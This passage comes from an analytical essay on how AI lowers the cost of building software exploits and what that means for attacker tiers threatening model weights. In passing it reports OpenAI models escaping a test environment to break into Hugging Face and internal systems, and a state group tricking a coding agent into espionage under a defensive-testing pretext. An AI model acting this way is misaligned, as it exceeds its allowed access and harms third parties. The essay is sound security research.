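Hacktron's April test shows how much of the cost can be human labour. At $150 an hour, 20 hours of expert guidance would cost $3,000, more than Hacktron paid for the model. The target, an old copy of Chrome's underlying code inside the chat program Discord, was also easier to exploit than an up-to-date browser because Hacktron could use flaws that Google had already fixed.

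XBOW attacked a much harder target. It chained three flaws that Google had not yet fixed to take over a Windows computer when the user opened a web page. Its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The $250,000 reported in headlines is the bounty Google paid for the finished exploit chain, not the cost of developing it.

XBOW reports that its AI charges came to about $40,000. This is closer to a cost per search than Xint's figure, because it covers everything the agents tried during the six days, including parts that XBOW didn't use. One of those parts failed because Google already knew about the flaw, so XBOW replaced it with one of its spares.

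But the $40,000 does not include the earlier months of work. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. The second presumably went faster partly because the company had learned from the first. Researchers also did important work during the six days. They chose targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine, while the agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts.

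Dolan-Gavitt, who built the winning chain at XBOW with the agents, estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) that four people would have needed six to nine months to build a Chrome chain before language models. If each had cost $20,000 a month, wages would have totaled $480,000 to $720,000. One researcher for a week at the same rate costs about $5,000, and AI charges bring the new chain's total to about $45,000. On these assumptions, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 11 to 16. The factor is smaller if the new chain's cost includes XBOW's earlier months of work, and the estimate for the older method is one expert's recollection.

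This fall is much smaller than 50,000-fold but more meaningful, because it compares one full Chrome chain with another. XBOW's result is also the best confirmed of the four, since Google examined the chain and stood to lose $250,000 by accepting it.

Calif's timeline suggests that even when flaws are found quickly, exploiting them still takes work. The firm found its first flaw at the beginning of March and the others about a month later. It had the full chain working on Windows at the beginning of May, but the chain failed too often, so Calif spent a couple more weeks on it, on and off. An exploit that fails half the time can be good enough to demonstrate a flaw, but it usually isn't good enough for spying, because a failed attempt may crash the program and alert the victim.

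### What governments have measured

Government testers don't sell security products, but they have focused more on what models can do than on what it costs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did publish a cost in March 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The centre had AI models attack a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about £65, and the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier.

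However, none of the public models finished the attack. The £65 was the price of a failed attempt, so a cost per successful attack can't be calculated. The Centre also noted that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Models improved quickly after that. The UK's AI Security Institute has a set of 95 short tasks that test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 had passed 52.4 percent. This suggests that the gains were not limited to Anthropic's models.

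The two leading models were less evenly matched at exploiting flaws in Chrome. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview did markedly better than GPT-5.5 in the first results from ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed with Bugcrowd, a firm that sells security services. Each model starts with a known flaw and earns points for each stage it completes on the way to a full exploit. Models with similar scores on short tasks can therefore differ greatly in their ability to turn a flaw into an exploit, which is the step attackers most need.

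The most relevant tests for poorer attackers are those of open-weight models, which anyone can run unmonitored because their developers publish the weights. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best closed models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June.

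| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Full exploits for 41 known Chrome flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

Kimi K3 earned its score of 32 percent entirely through partial progress and never reached the last stage, in which attackers can run code of their choice. At the time of the test, it was not a substitute for the leading closed models at writing Chrome exploits, even when it was given the flaw.

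Kimi K3 was better at attacking a simulated network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI don't give a dollar cost for these attempts. At the roughly $1 per million tokens that Hacktron paid in April, all ten would cost up to about $1,000, though prices differ between models.

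The simulation was easy because UK AISI and CAISI gave the model its initial access, deliberately built a route through the network, and had nobody defending it. They also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access, but an AI developer's network should be larger and better defended.

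Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary customer can get from those models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, which it cannot undo.

The abilities of the best closed models become widely available once open-weight models catch up, and the lag may be getting shorter. UK AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and simulated networks. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, it found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks shrank in 2026.

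### AI exploits outside the laboratory

On May 11, 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The criminal group's exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check that many systems require besides a password.

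The group planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google found out beforehand and told the maker of the affected tool, which issued a patch. The criminals' own mistakes had probably also interfered with the exploit. Google had high confidence that they had used AI but did not identify the model. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not believe it was its own model, Gemini.

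Nobody has published what the exploit cost, so this case is little help in estimating price. It does show that criminals outside a research team could both find and exploit a flaw with AI's help, though the target was much easier to attack than Chrome. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a mistake in the administration tool's logic, of a kind that older automated tools tend to miss. An attacker who gets past a second login check normally still needs the password. But administration tools often control many other machines, so breaking into one can be more useful to a thief than breaking into a browser.

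An accident at OpenAI is evidence of greater ability. In July 2026 the company disclosed that several of its strongest models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw in the process. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so customers would not have had quite the same models. Still, the models got into another company's real systems, and a test on a simulated network cannot show that a model can do this.

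In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were moving from simple requests to systems in which several AI agents work together in real attacks. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state groups and criminals are adopting these systems. One of them wrote and launched exploits without human input, but Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that the flaws already had patches. The attackers had automated the use of n-days, which is cheaper and easier than finding a zero-day.

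### The software around model weights

Most published costs are for flaws in browsers and in operating systems on which the attacker already has an account. There is less evidence on the servers, login systems and virtual-machine software that protect model weights, and it is more mixed.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which could let a customer interfere with the host computer. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw could become part of an exploit chain, but the model could not produce a working exploit. The model also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, which protect connections and prove identities. One let an attacker bypass a check on digital certificates. Carlini and colleagues give no costs for either search.

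Public source code probably made many of these searches cheaper. Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems by reconstructing readable code from the finished programs, but it still needed copies of those programs. An outsider can download Linux or buy a firewall and let a model work on it for weeks, but usually can't get a copy of the access control software that an AI developer wrote for its own use.

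Anthropic's failed runs on OpenBSD cost only money, but someone who can only test an attack on the developer's live system also risks being discovered each time an attempt fails.

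## Whether cheaper discovery lowers exploit prices

In August 2026 XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI to build a Chrome exploit chain. A few months earlier, the broker Crowdfense was still advertising payments of up to $1.5 million for one. A simple prediction from this gap is that prices should fall as AI lets many more people find the flaws behind exploits, because exploits were expensive when few people could find them.

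The prediction also depends on the rarely stated assumption that an exploit sold now is the same product as one sold five years ago, which is false if exploits now stop working sooner.

### How much of the price pays for discovery

Ellis names six things that determine what a buyer will pay: upkeep, loss of value over time, the risk of detection, the availability of substitutes, the buyer's ability to turn an exploit into a result, and rediscovery. The cost of finding the flaw is additional, and for the best-defended products it may be the smaller part of the total. Ellis estimates that within 12 to 18 months, maintaining a chain against such a product costs more than discovering and developing it did. In his example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of upkeep a month, discovery and development would therefore cost $2.4 million to $3.6 million, or roughly a third to a half of the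 price. He gives no data for the estimate, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Exploit chains against phones have also become longer. Ellis cites a 2019 talk in which the exploit researcher Mark Dowd said that taking over an iPhone required about five parts in 2015 and about ten in 2019. If, for illustration, each part had a 2 percent chance of failing in any month because Apple changed something, a chain of five parts would have about a 10 percent chance of breaking each month, and a chain of ten about 18 percent. Somebody has to repair the chain each time it breaks. AI may make repairs cheaper too, since a team with a stock of spare flaws can swap one in, as XBOW did.

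Falling prices are more plausible for firewalls, mail gateways and other equipment at the edge of a company's network than for phones, because discovery is probably a larger share of the cost. Ellis thinks the makers of this equipment have not hardened it the way Apple and Google have hardened phones and browsers. An attacker may need only one or two flaws, and Crowdfense's $100,000 price for a firewall exploit leaves little money for years of upkeep. Such equipment also stands between outsiders and model weights.

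### Which flaws AI has made easy to find

Defenders are finding more software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a selected group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology companies that could not get the model. In Linux, a first search evidently left many flaws undiscovered. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a team at Arizona State University using older OpenAI models found around 300 flaws, then around 600 with a better workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on known flaws.

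The abundance varies by programming language, though. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws already found by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding them. They told each model which files to examine and gave it four attempts. The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript programs and 63 percent of those in PHP programs, two languages common on websites. It found only 31 percent of those in C, which is used in much of the internet's older infrastructure, including the encryption libraries and web server in the test.

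Stronger models have had trouble with C as well. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a test on six flaws that Anthropic's public patches had linked to Mythos. Although the models were told which file to search, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable success rate, and all three models are now out of date. Still, the claim that AI makes discovery abundant fit website code much better than infrastructure code in mid-2026.

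### Forces on the price

Several changes should push prices down. More people can offer exploits, and some customers can search for themselves instead of buying. Sellers also find it harder to promise that nobody else has the same flaw, a promise that can double a price. And customers have less reason to pay for a zero-day if they can use a cheaper substitute, such as an exploit for a flaw whose fix is public but has not yet reached users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which an open-weight model turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

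Other changes push prices up. If makers fix flaws faster, fewer exploits survive long enough to sell, and customers who want continuous access have to replace theirs more often. Breaking into hardened products takes longer exploit chains. Few people can make an exploit work reliably and keep it working, and they can charge more if every seller has more flaws to develop.

Outside researchers have also shifted their search for flaws away from the Glasswing firms' products. They did not get Mythos Preview, and those who had specialised in these products now had to compete with it. Mosk found that researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as active as before. These researchers were mostly hunting for bounties, but someone who sells to brokers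 has the same incentive to leave a product once its maker has a better tool. Exploits could become scarcer for the products of Microsoft, Cisco and the other Glasswing firms and more plentiful elsewhere.

It is too early to say that attackers are running short of usable flaws. Mosk found that, among flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed, the share attackers were already using fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share could have fallen only because the firms disclosed many more flaws.

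### A worked example with invented numbers

A shorter expected life lowers the most a buyer should pay for an exploit. For example, a spy agency might value each month of access to a target at $100,000 and pay $20,000 a month for upkeep, so each working month is worth $80,000 to it. If the chance that the exploit stops working is *h* every month, its expected life is 1/*h* months, and the most the agency should pay for it is $80,000/*h*.

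All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Long life | Short life | Short life, cheaper to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying each month | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Expected life | 20 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Most the agency would pay for one | $1.6 million | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Cost of finding and building one | $300,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Exploits needed for 20 months, on average | 1 | 5 | 5 |
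| Cost of making that many | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |

From the first column to the second, the most the agency would pay for an exploit falls by 80 percent, although the exploit is as hard to find as before. Producing 20 months of access now costs five times as much, even though someone watching only the market would conclude that exploits had become cheap. In the last column, AI also makes each exploit five times cheaper to find and build, which returns the cost of 20 months of access to its original level.

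A thief who wants to copy a file once needs a working exploit for less time than an agency that wants to read somebody's messages for two years. Suppose the thief needs it for only one month. The long-lived exploit has a 95 percent chance of surviving that month, and the short-lived one has a 75 percent chance. If both sell for the most the agency would pay, the thief pays 80 percent less for the short-lived exploit and loses only a modest amount of reliability. So when prices fall only because exploits expire quickly, the shorter lifespan gives a company guarding model weights little protection. It gives more if the theft takes many months, or if the thief has to buy the exploit long before using it.

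### The half-day

In August 2026 d'Antoine based her idea of the half-day on this shorter life. A half-day is a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily, and in her words it is already "halfway to n" before anyone has found it. The label depends on the software and not on how the seller found the flaw, so a flaw that a researcher finds by hand in a popular browser is still a half-day.

She thinks popular products will be the most affected. Many of the best people in the trade have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models on the targets they know best, which are also the ones spies most want to break into. Sellers also face new risks. A customer may have already found the same flaw, or a rival may be selling it. If the seller used somebody else's AI tool, that may have revealed the flaw.

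D'Antoine expects volatility rather than a steady fall in prices. She says the market could become "both over and undersupplied very quickly" depending on the product, the type of exploit, the time of year and the best open models available. This could happen if a new model led dozens of people to offer similar exploits and the products' makers then fixed the flaws, leaving nobody with a working exploit a month later. She also argues that half-days still have value and that customers must now weigh the risk of expiry before they buy, whereas they used to think about it mainly once a flaw became public.

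Her firm, Margin Research, works in offensive security, so it benefits if customers decide they need expert help to judge how long an exploit will last. That doesn't make her wrong, but the idea depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw, which other people have tried to measure.

### How often searchers find the same flaw

Evidence from before AI suggested that zero-days could stay secret for years. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a small private collection of them. As Ellis summarises it, other people found 5.76 percent of the flaws per year and under 1 percent within 90 days, and a typical flaw lasted 6.9 years. Rediscovery alone, at that yearly rate, would have meant an average life of about 17 years, so other causes, such as makers rewriting the code, probably ended many of these exploits.

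Herr, Schneier and Morris disputed the low rate the same year in a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. Using public records, they put rediscovery at 12.7 percent overall, with 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. Earlier studies had found 4.6 percent for Chrome and 9 percent for less mature software. Part of the disagreement arises because RAND studied flaws their owners had kept secret, while the Belfer team studied reported flaws, which are probably easier to find. Ellis treats the 2017 figures as a minimum for today's rate.

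By early 2026, security reports for Linux had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, according to Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct. Duplicates were arriving daily, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Another Linux developer, Greg KH (2026), described in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* how different groups reported the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. By May, Linux's documentation noted that flaws found with AI turn up among several researchers "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The project now generally treats such flaws as public because, according to the maintainers, secrecy does little good when several people can find the same flaw with common tools (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux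 Security Workflow*, 2026).

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026), by a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws were reported to the project more than once. This is the closest thing to a rediscovery rate, but it is an informal guess about one program. It also covers flaws that people chose to report, while RAND's figure of under 1 percent in 90 days covers flaws that people chose to keep. The two rates are not comparable enough to calculate an increase, but a difference this large is hard to attribute entirely to the choice of flaws.

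Controlled comparisons seem to show the opposite, that different AI tools find mostly different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they produced, one was found by all three models, 20 by two and 100 by only one. Contrast Security found that AI tools agreed on 5 percent of findings (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). Both companies sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise gaps in other tools.

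Both kinds of evidence can be right. Two searchers may rarely find the same flaws, but when many people search at once, someone else may find most of what each of them has found. In Echo's results, a flaw found by one model had about a 16 percent chance of also being found by any particular other model. If *n* other people search independently and each has a chance *p* of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 16 percent and ten other searchers, that is more than 80 percent.

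This calculation treats every flaw as equally hard to find, but difficulty varies. In the *HoF-Bench* test, 21 of the 95 flaws were found by all ten models and 11 were found by none. Someone who holds one of the 21 should expect others to find it almost at once, while ten more searches by similar models would find few, if any, of the 11. False alarms may also make agreement between models look too low. Bagnall remarked that each of Samba's invalid reports was invalid in its own way, so any false alarms left among Echo's 121 potential issues would probably count as findings by a single model.

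Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with its models isn't yet enough to settle whether cheaper discovery lowers exploit prices. VulnCheck counted only two entries marked as duplicates, but maintainers, who would be most likely to notice duplicates, had received less than a tenth of the findings five months into Project Glasswing.

### AISLE's argument that hard flaws gain value

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, accepts much of this but concludes that discovery is not becoming a commodity. He argues that when everyone puts the same question to the same few public models, they all find the same flaws, which are then worth almost nothing. The value moves to flaws that only one searcher can find. Better models don't end this, because each one makes some hard flaws easy to find and brings new ones within reach of the best searchers.

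His main evidence is that the top broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million "today". If discovery had become cheap, he says, the new supply would have pushed these prices down. But the offers were for different kinds of exploit chain. Crowdfense also made the highest ones in 2024, well before discovery costs fell sharply in 2026, so they can't show how the market responded to that fall.

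Vlcek works for AISLE, and his article ends by offering readers an audit with the company's AI engine. AISLE's customers have to believe that this engine finds flaws a public model would miss. The company's own *HoF-Bench* makes that harder to believe, because twelve runs across three cheap models found 70 of its 95 discoveries again for $66 in total. However, Simecek and colleagues had told the models which files to search, and finding the right file in a large program may be much of the work. The models may also have seen descriptions of the flaws in training. Still, the flaws seem to have been exclusive to AISLE partly because it knew where to look, and a larger search budget can replace that knowledge.

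The argument works better as an account of a single moment than as a forecast of high prices. If each new model makes hard flaws easy, a buyer who pays a premium for a hard flaw may find that it becomes easy at the next release, which is close to d'Antoine's half-day. The two authors differ mostly in which exploits they have in mind, and both views are compatible with the divided market Ellis describes, with a few long chains that rich governments buy and maintain at great expense, a large supply of cheap tools, and less and less in between.

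Vlcek also points out that the flaws that have hurt companies most were often technically ordinary, which matters more for model weights than his price series does. One of his examples is MOVEit, a file-transfer program in which an ordinary type of mistake led to breaches at thousands of organisations. The flaw was valuable because the program was exposed to the internet, many companies used it, and nobody but the attackers knew about the flaw. A thief seeking model weights could likewise use an ordinary flaw, as long as it is undiscovered and in something the AI developer uses. Some of those flaws will be in products that few people have searched with AI, where a cheap search may be enough to find one and the exploit may keep working for longer than one against Chrome.

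### What a price can signal

A high advertised price shows that somebody would pay a lot for a particular product, but not that exploits are costly for attackers. A government with its own AI search team can find the easier exploits itself instead of buying them from a broker, and price lists don't reflect its savings. If many customers do this, brokers mainly sell the exploits that customers can't find themselves, so the average price rises even as most attackers spend less.

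Low prices are just as ambiguous. An exploit may sell for little because it is easy to make or because it will soon stop working, and a short-lived exploit can be almost as useful to a thief who needs to break in only once, this week. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst would have to follow one type of exploit, such as those against a particular firewall, and record what it cost to make, how many weeks it worked, and what it sold for. Brokers' published prices are not enough for this because they show only what brokers offer to pay.

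## Whether cheap exploits move attackers up a tier

Brokers' price lists do not show what attackers spend, but AI has clearly made some exploits cheaper to build. This could undermine security plans that sort attackers into tiers, such as RAND's five classes from OC1 to OC5. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Planners sort attackers into tiers by their resources and reserve some defences for the better-resourced tiers.
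2. Exploits are expensive, and this is part of what separates the tiers.
3. AI removes that expense.
4. So attackers in a weaker tier can now do what planners expected only from a stronger one.

The argument works best for lone professionals and criminal syndicates. It says little about states, which could already afford exploits.

### Premise 1: tiers rest on resources

RAND defines its classes by resources, so on a literal reading cheap exploits cannot move an attacker up a tier. They do change how much an operation of a given class can achieve, which RAND records separately in its feasibility scores.

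It is more accurate to say that the tiers stay the same and the attackers in some of them get stronger. This distinction affects what planners look for. If they expect attackers to change tier, they will watch for small gangs that have acquired a syndicate's money and staff. They may find none, even though the same gangs could have become much more dangerous with no more money than before.

### Premise 2: costly exploits help separate the tiers

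RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what one Chrome browser exploit might cost to buy or develop. The table compares this with XBOW's AI bill of about $40,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain in August 2026, and with a hypothetical price of $5,000, one-hundredth of RAND's figure.

| Class | Budget | One exploit at $500,000 | At $40,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 500 times the budget | 40 times | 5 times |
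| OC2 | $10,000 | 50 times the budget | 4 times | Half |
| OC3 | $1 million | Half the budget | 4% | 0.5% |
| OC4 | $10 million | 5% of the budget | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 0.05% of the budget | 0.004% | 0.0005% |

A fall in the price of an exploit from $500,000 to $5,000 makes little difference except to OC2 and OC3 attackers. A syndicate running an OC3 operation can buy 200 exploits with its entire budget instead of two. The lone professional in OC2, who had only a fiftieth of the old price, can now buy two. The amateur in OC1 still can't afford one. An OC4 operation saves $495,000 per exploit, which is less than 5 percent of its budget.

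RAND thinks that defences able to stop an attacker with two zero-days can fail against an attacker with 50, so the number of exploits matters as well as their price. An OC4 budget would pay for 50 exploits at $200,000 each. The price would have to fall to $20,000 for an OC3 budget to buy that many, and to $200 for an OC2 budget. XBOW's chain used three flaws, so its AI bill came to about $13,000 per flaw, which is already below the OC3 figure.

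A syndicate could not simply repeat XBOW's work 17 times, though. Later searches of the same program increasingly find flaws that earlier ones already found, and 50 flaws in Chrome would not give the syndicate 50 ways into the servers that hold a model's weights. It would also have to spend some of its money on other things.

RAND mentions the $500,000 exploit to warn against pricing an attack in this way. States stockpile tools and reuse them many times, so each additional attack costs them much less than developing the tools did. If a state uses a $500,000 exploit in 100 operations, the exploit costs $5,000 per operation, leaving aside upkeep and the risk that a victim discovers it. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so reuse on this scale is at least conceivable. If exploit costs fell a hundredfold, someone who breaks in only once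 would therefore pay about as much per attack as a busy intelligence agency did before the fall.

The price of exploits therefore did little to hold states back, but it could still hold back a syndicate that had to buy or build its first exploit.

Another objection is that exploits are only a small part of what attackers use. Only six of RAND's 38 attack vectors depend directly on software flaws. The other 32 include stolen passwords, bribes, wiretaps and break-ins. RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and none of the eight depends directly on software flaws. One of them is getting a trained agent hired by the company, and even unlimited free exploits would not help a syndicate do that.

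This is a good reason to doubt that cheap exploits give a syndicate the capabilities of a state. But counting vectors overstates the objection, because an attacker needs only enough of them to reach the weights. A company that has made bribery and break-ins almost impossible can still lose its weights through software. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. The classes also differ in degree. OC3 scores 2 on zero-days at scale and OC4 scores 4, a gap that cheap exploits could narrow.

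In RAND's newer report on protecting AI know-how, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. If they are right, an amateur who wants a company's secret technique may never have needed an exploit, because a researcher could reveal it in conversation. This applies much less to weights, because nobody can convey two terabytes of data by talking.

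### Premise 3: AI removes the cost of exploits

Cheaper exploits lower the cost barrier to moving up a tier, but the evidence doesn't show that they remove it. A researcher at XBOW estimates that the cost of a Chrome exploit chain fell by a factor of roughly 11 to 16, but hardly any comparable figures exist for the servers and login systems around model weights. An attacker may also have to replace exploits more often as other people find the same flaws.

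The saving also depends on which models an attacker can use. Hacktron, the security firm that built an exploit chain against an outdated version of Chrome in April, gave several models the same working exploit and a new target. Two frontier models gained control of the target, while three open-weight models did not. Hacktron also tested models on 15 real flaws in a web application and found that open-weight models were quickly catching up with frontier models at finding them. Attackers who rely on open-weight models may therefore be able to find flaws cheaply some time before they can exploit them cheaply.

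Exploit costs fall at different times for different attackers, probably later for those who cannot get or keep access to the best closed models. These are often the poorer attackers, for whom the calculated change is largest. If open-weight models keep improving, this delay won't protect a security plan for long.

### Which defences would change level

RAND's placement rule can be used to test the conclusion. The rule starts protection against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. For example, if OC3's score on a vector rose from 1 to 2, the matching countermeasure would move from SL4 to SL3. The scores for the six software vectors show where this could happen.

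| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | Protection starts at | Change that would lower the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | SL1 | None, already at the lowest level |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL1 | None, already at the lowest level |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL2 | OC1 rises above 1: SL1 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL2 | OC1 rises above 1: SL1 |
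| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL3 | OC2 rises above 1: SL2 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL3 | OC2 rises above 1: SL2 |

OC3 already scores above 1 on all six, so cheap exploits cannot lower any of these protections from SL4 to SL3. They can only lower some from SL3 to SL2 or from SL2 to SL1. This fits the budget arithmetic, in which the lower attacker classes gain the most.

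The score for individual zero-days is probably the closest to changing. To give OC1 a score of 2, RAND's experts would have to believe that an amateur with $1,000 and several days has more than a 20 percent chance of using one successfully against an average technology company. Other RAND researchers found in June 2026 that AI agents put offensive operations within reach of novices. That makes a higher score more plausible, but the finding does not include a success rate for zero-days. There is less reason to raise OC2's score on zero-days at scale, because the lone professional would need dozens of working exploits for $10,000. Published experiments have found flaws at that price, but working exploits have cost far more.

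The rule also misses the change that may matter most. If OC3's score on zero-days at scale rose from 2 to 4, syndicates would match OC4's present score, but the starting level would remain SL3. Yet if syndicates acquire stocks of zero-days like those of states, some of SL4's extra layers of defence would belong in SL3, by the same reasoning that put them in SL4.

RAND expected the scores to become outdated. Its reasons for thinking they might be too low include new insights and infrastructure that make existing attacks more accessible, a description that fits an AI model that writes exploits.

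### SL3 already assumes zero-days

A plan fails in the way the conclusion predicts only if it assumes that zero-days are limited to a stronger tier of attackers, and RAND's plan does not. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, because they are insiders, "have zero-days", or have studied the system for longer than its developers. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes two independent security layers and a drastic reduction of the attack surface. RAND quotes the exploit researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability".

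This objection is strong for individual zero-days. A company that meets SL3 should already expect criminal gangs to have previously unknown exploits, whether they paid $500,000 or $5,000 for them. Falling exploit costs were a bigger problem for Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers, which excluded about ten non-state groups able to build novel attack chains with zero-days and did not anticipate that many others might learn to do the same.

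Two independent layers offer much less protection against a large stock of exploits than against a small one. If each exploit has a 5 percent chance of working against any given layer, an attacker with two exploits has about a 10 percent chance of getting through a particular layer and about a 1 percent chance of getting through both. With 50 exploits, the chances are 92 and 85 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, and real layers are never fully independent, but the example shows how a design that withstands a few zero-days can fail against many.

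So the conclusion is weakest for a syndicate's first exploit and strongest for its fiftieth.

### People, patience and access

A ten-person syndicate with a large stock of exploits would still lack an OC4 operation's staff of 100, its legal cover and its power to intercept communications. Cheap tools can also be hard to use. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device, but someone still has to get into the building and plug it in.

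The best reply is that AI also reduces the human labour an intrusion requires. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had tricked the agent into treating the work as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

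If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work, each of them can cover five to ten times as much. Ten professionals could then do what used to take 50 to 100, which approaches the headcount of an OC4 operation. This is an upper estimate, because many of the 100 people in OC4 do work that a coding agent can't do. The remaining human work may also grow, since people had to check the agent's findings in this campaign after it exaggerated some and invented others.

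The campaign is also better evidence about strong attackers than about weak ones. A state-sponsored group saved labour it could probably have paid for, and only a small number of its intrusions succeeded. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note that its tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the group's coordination of them and the number of targets were new. This makes it more plausible that a less capable group could copy the approach.

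In 2026 AI agents did more without human help. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A criminal group would not have had OpenAI's computing power or these models with reduced safeguards. But by November Google reported that both criminals and state groups were adopting systems of several AI agents for real attacks.

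In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski still thought that AI mostly let attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as missing patches and default passwords, on a larger scale, and did not yet get them into systems with sound basic security. The 2025 campaign fits that view, but the Hugging Face intrusion fits it less well because the models found a previously unknown flaw.

AI seems to have lowered the cost of sustained effort as well as labour. An agent can work around the clock for weeks for the cost of its tokens, although a longer intrusion gives the victim more chances to notice it. Physical access and state privileges remain as scarce as before. Insider access is harder to classify, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets many of an insider's advantages without recruiting anyone.

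### Three researchers and OpenAI's private code

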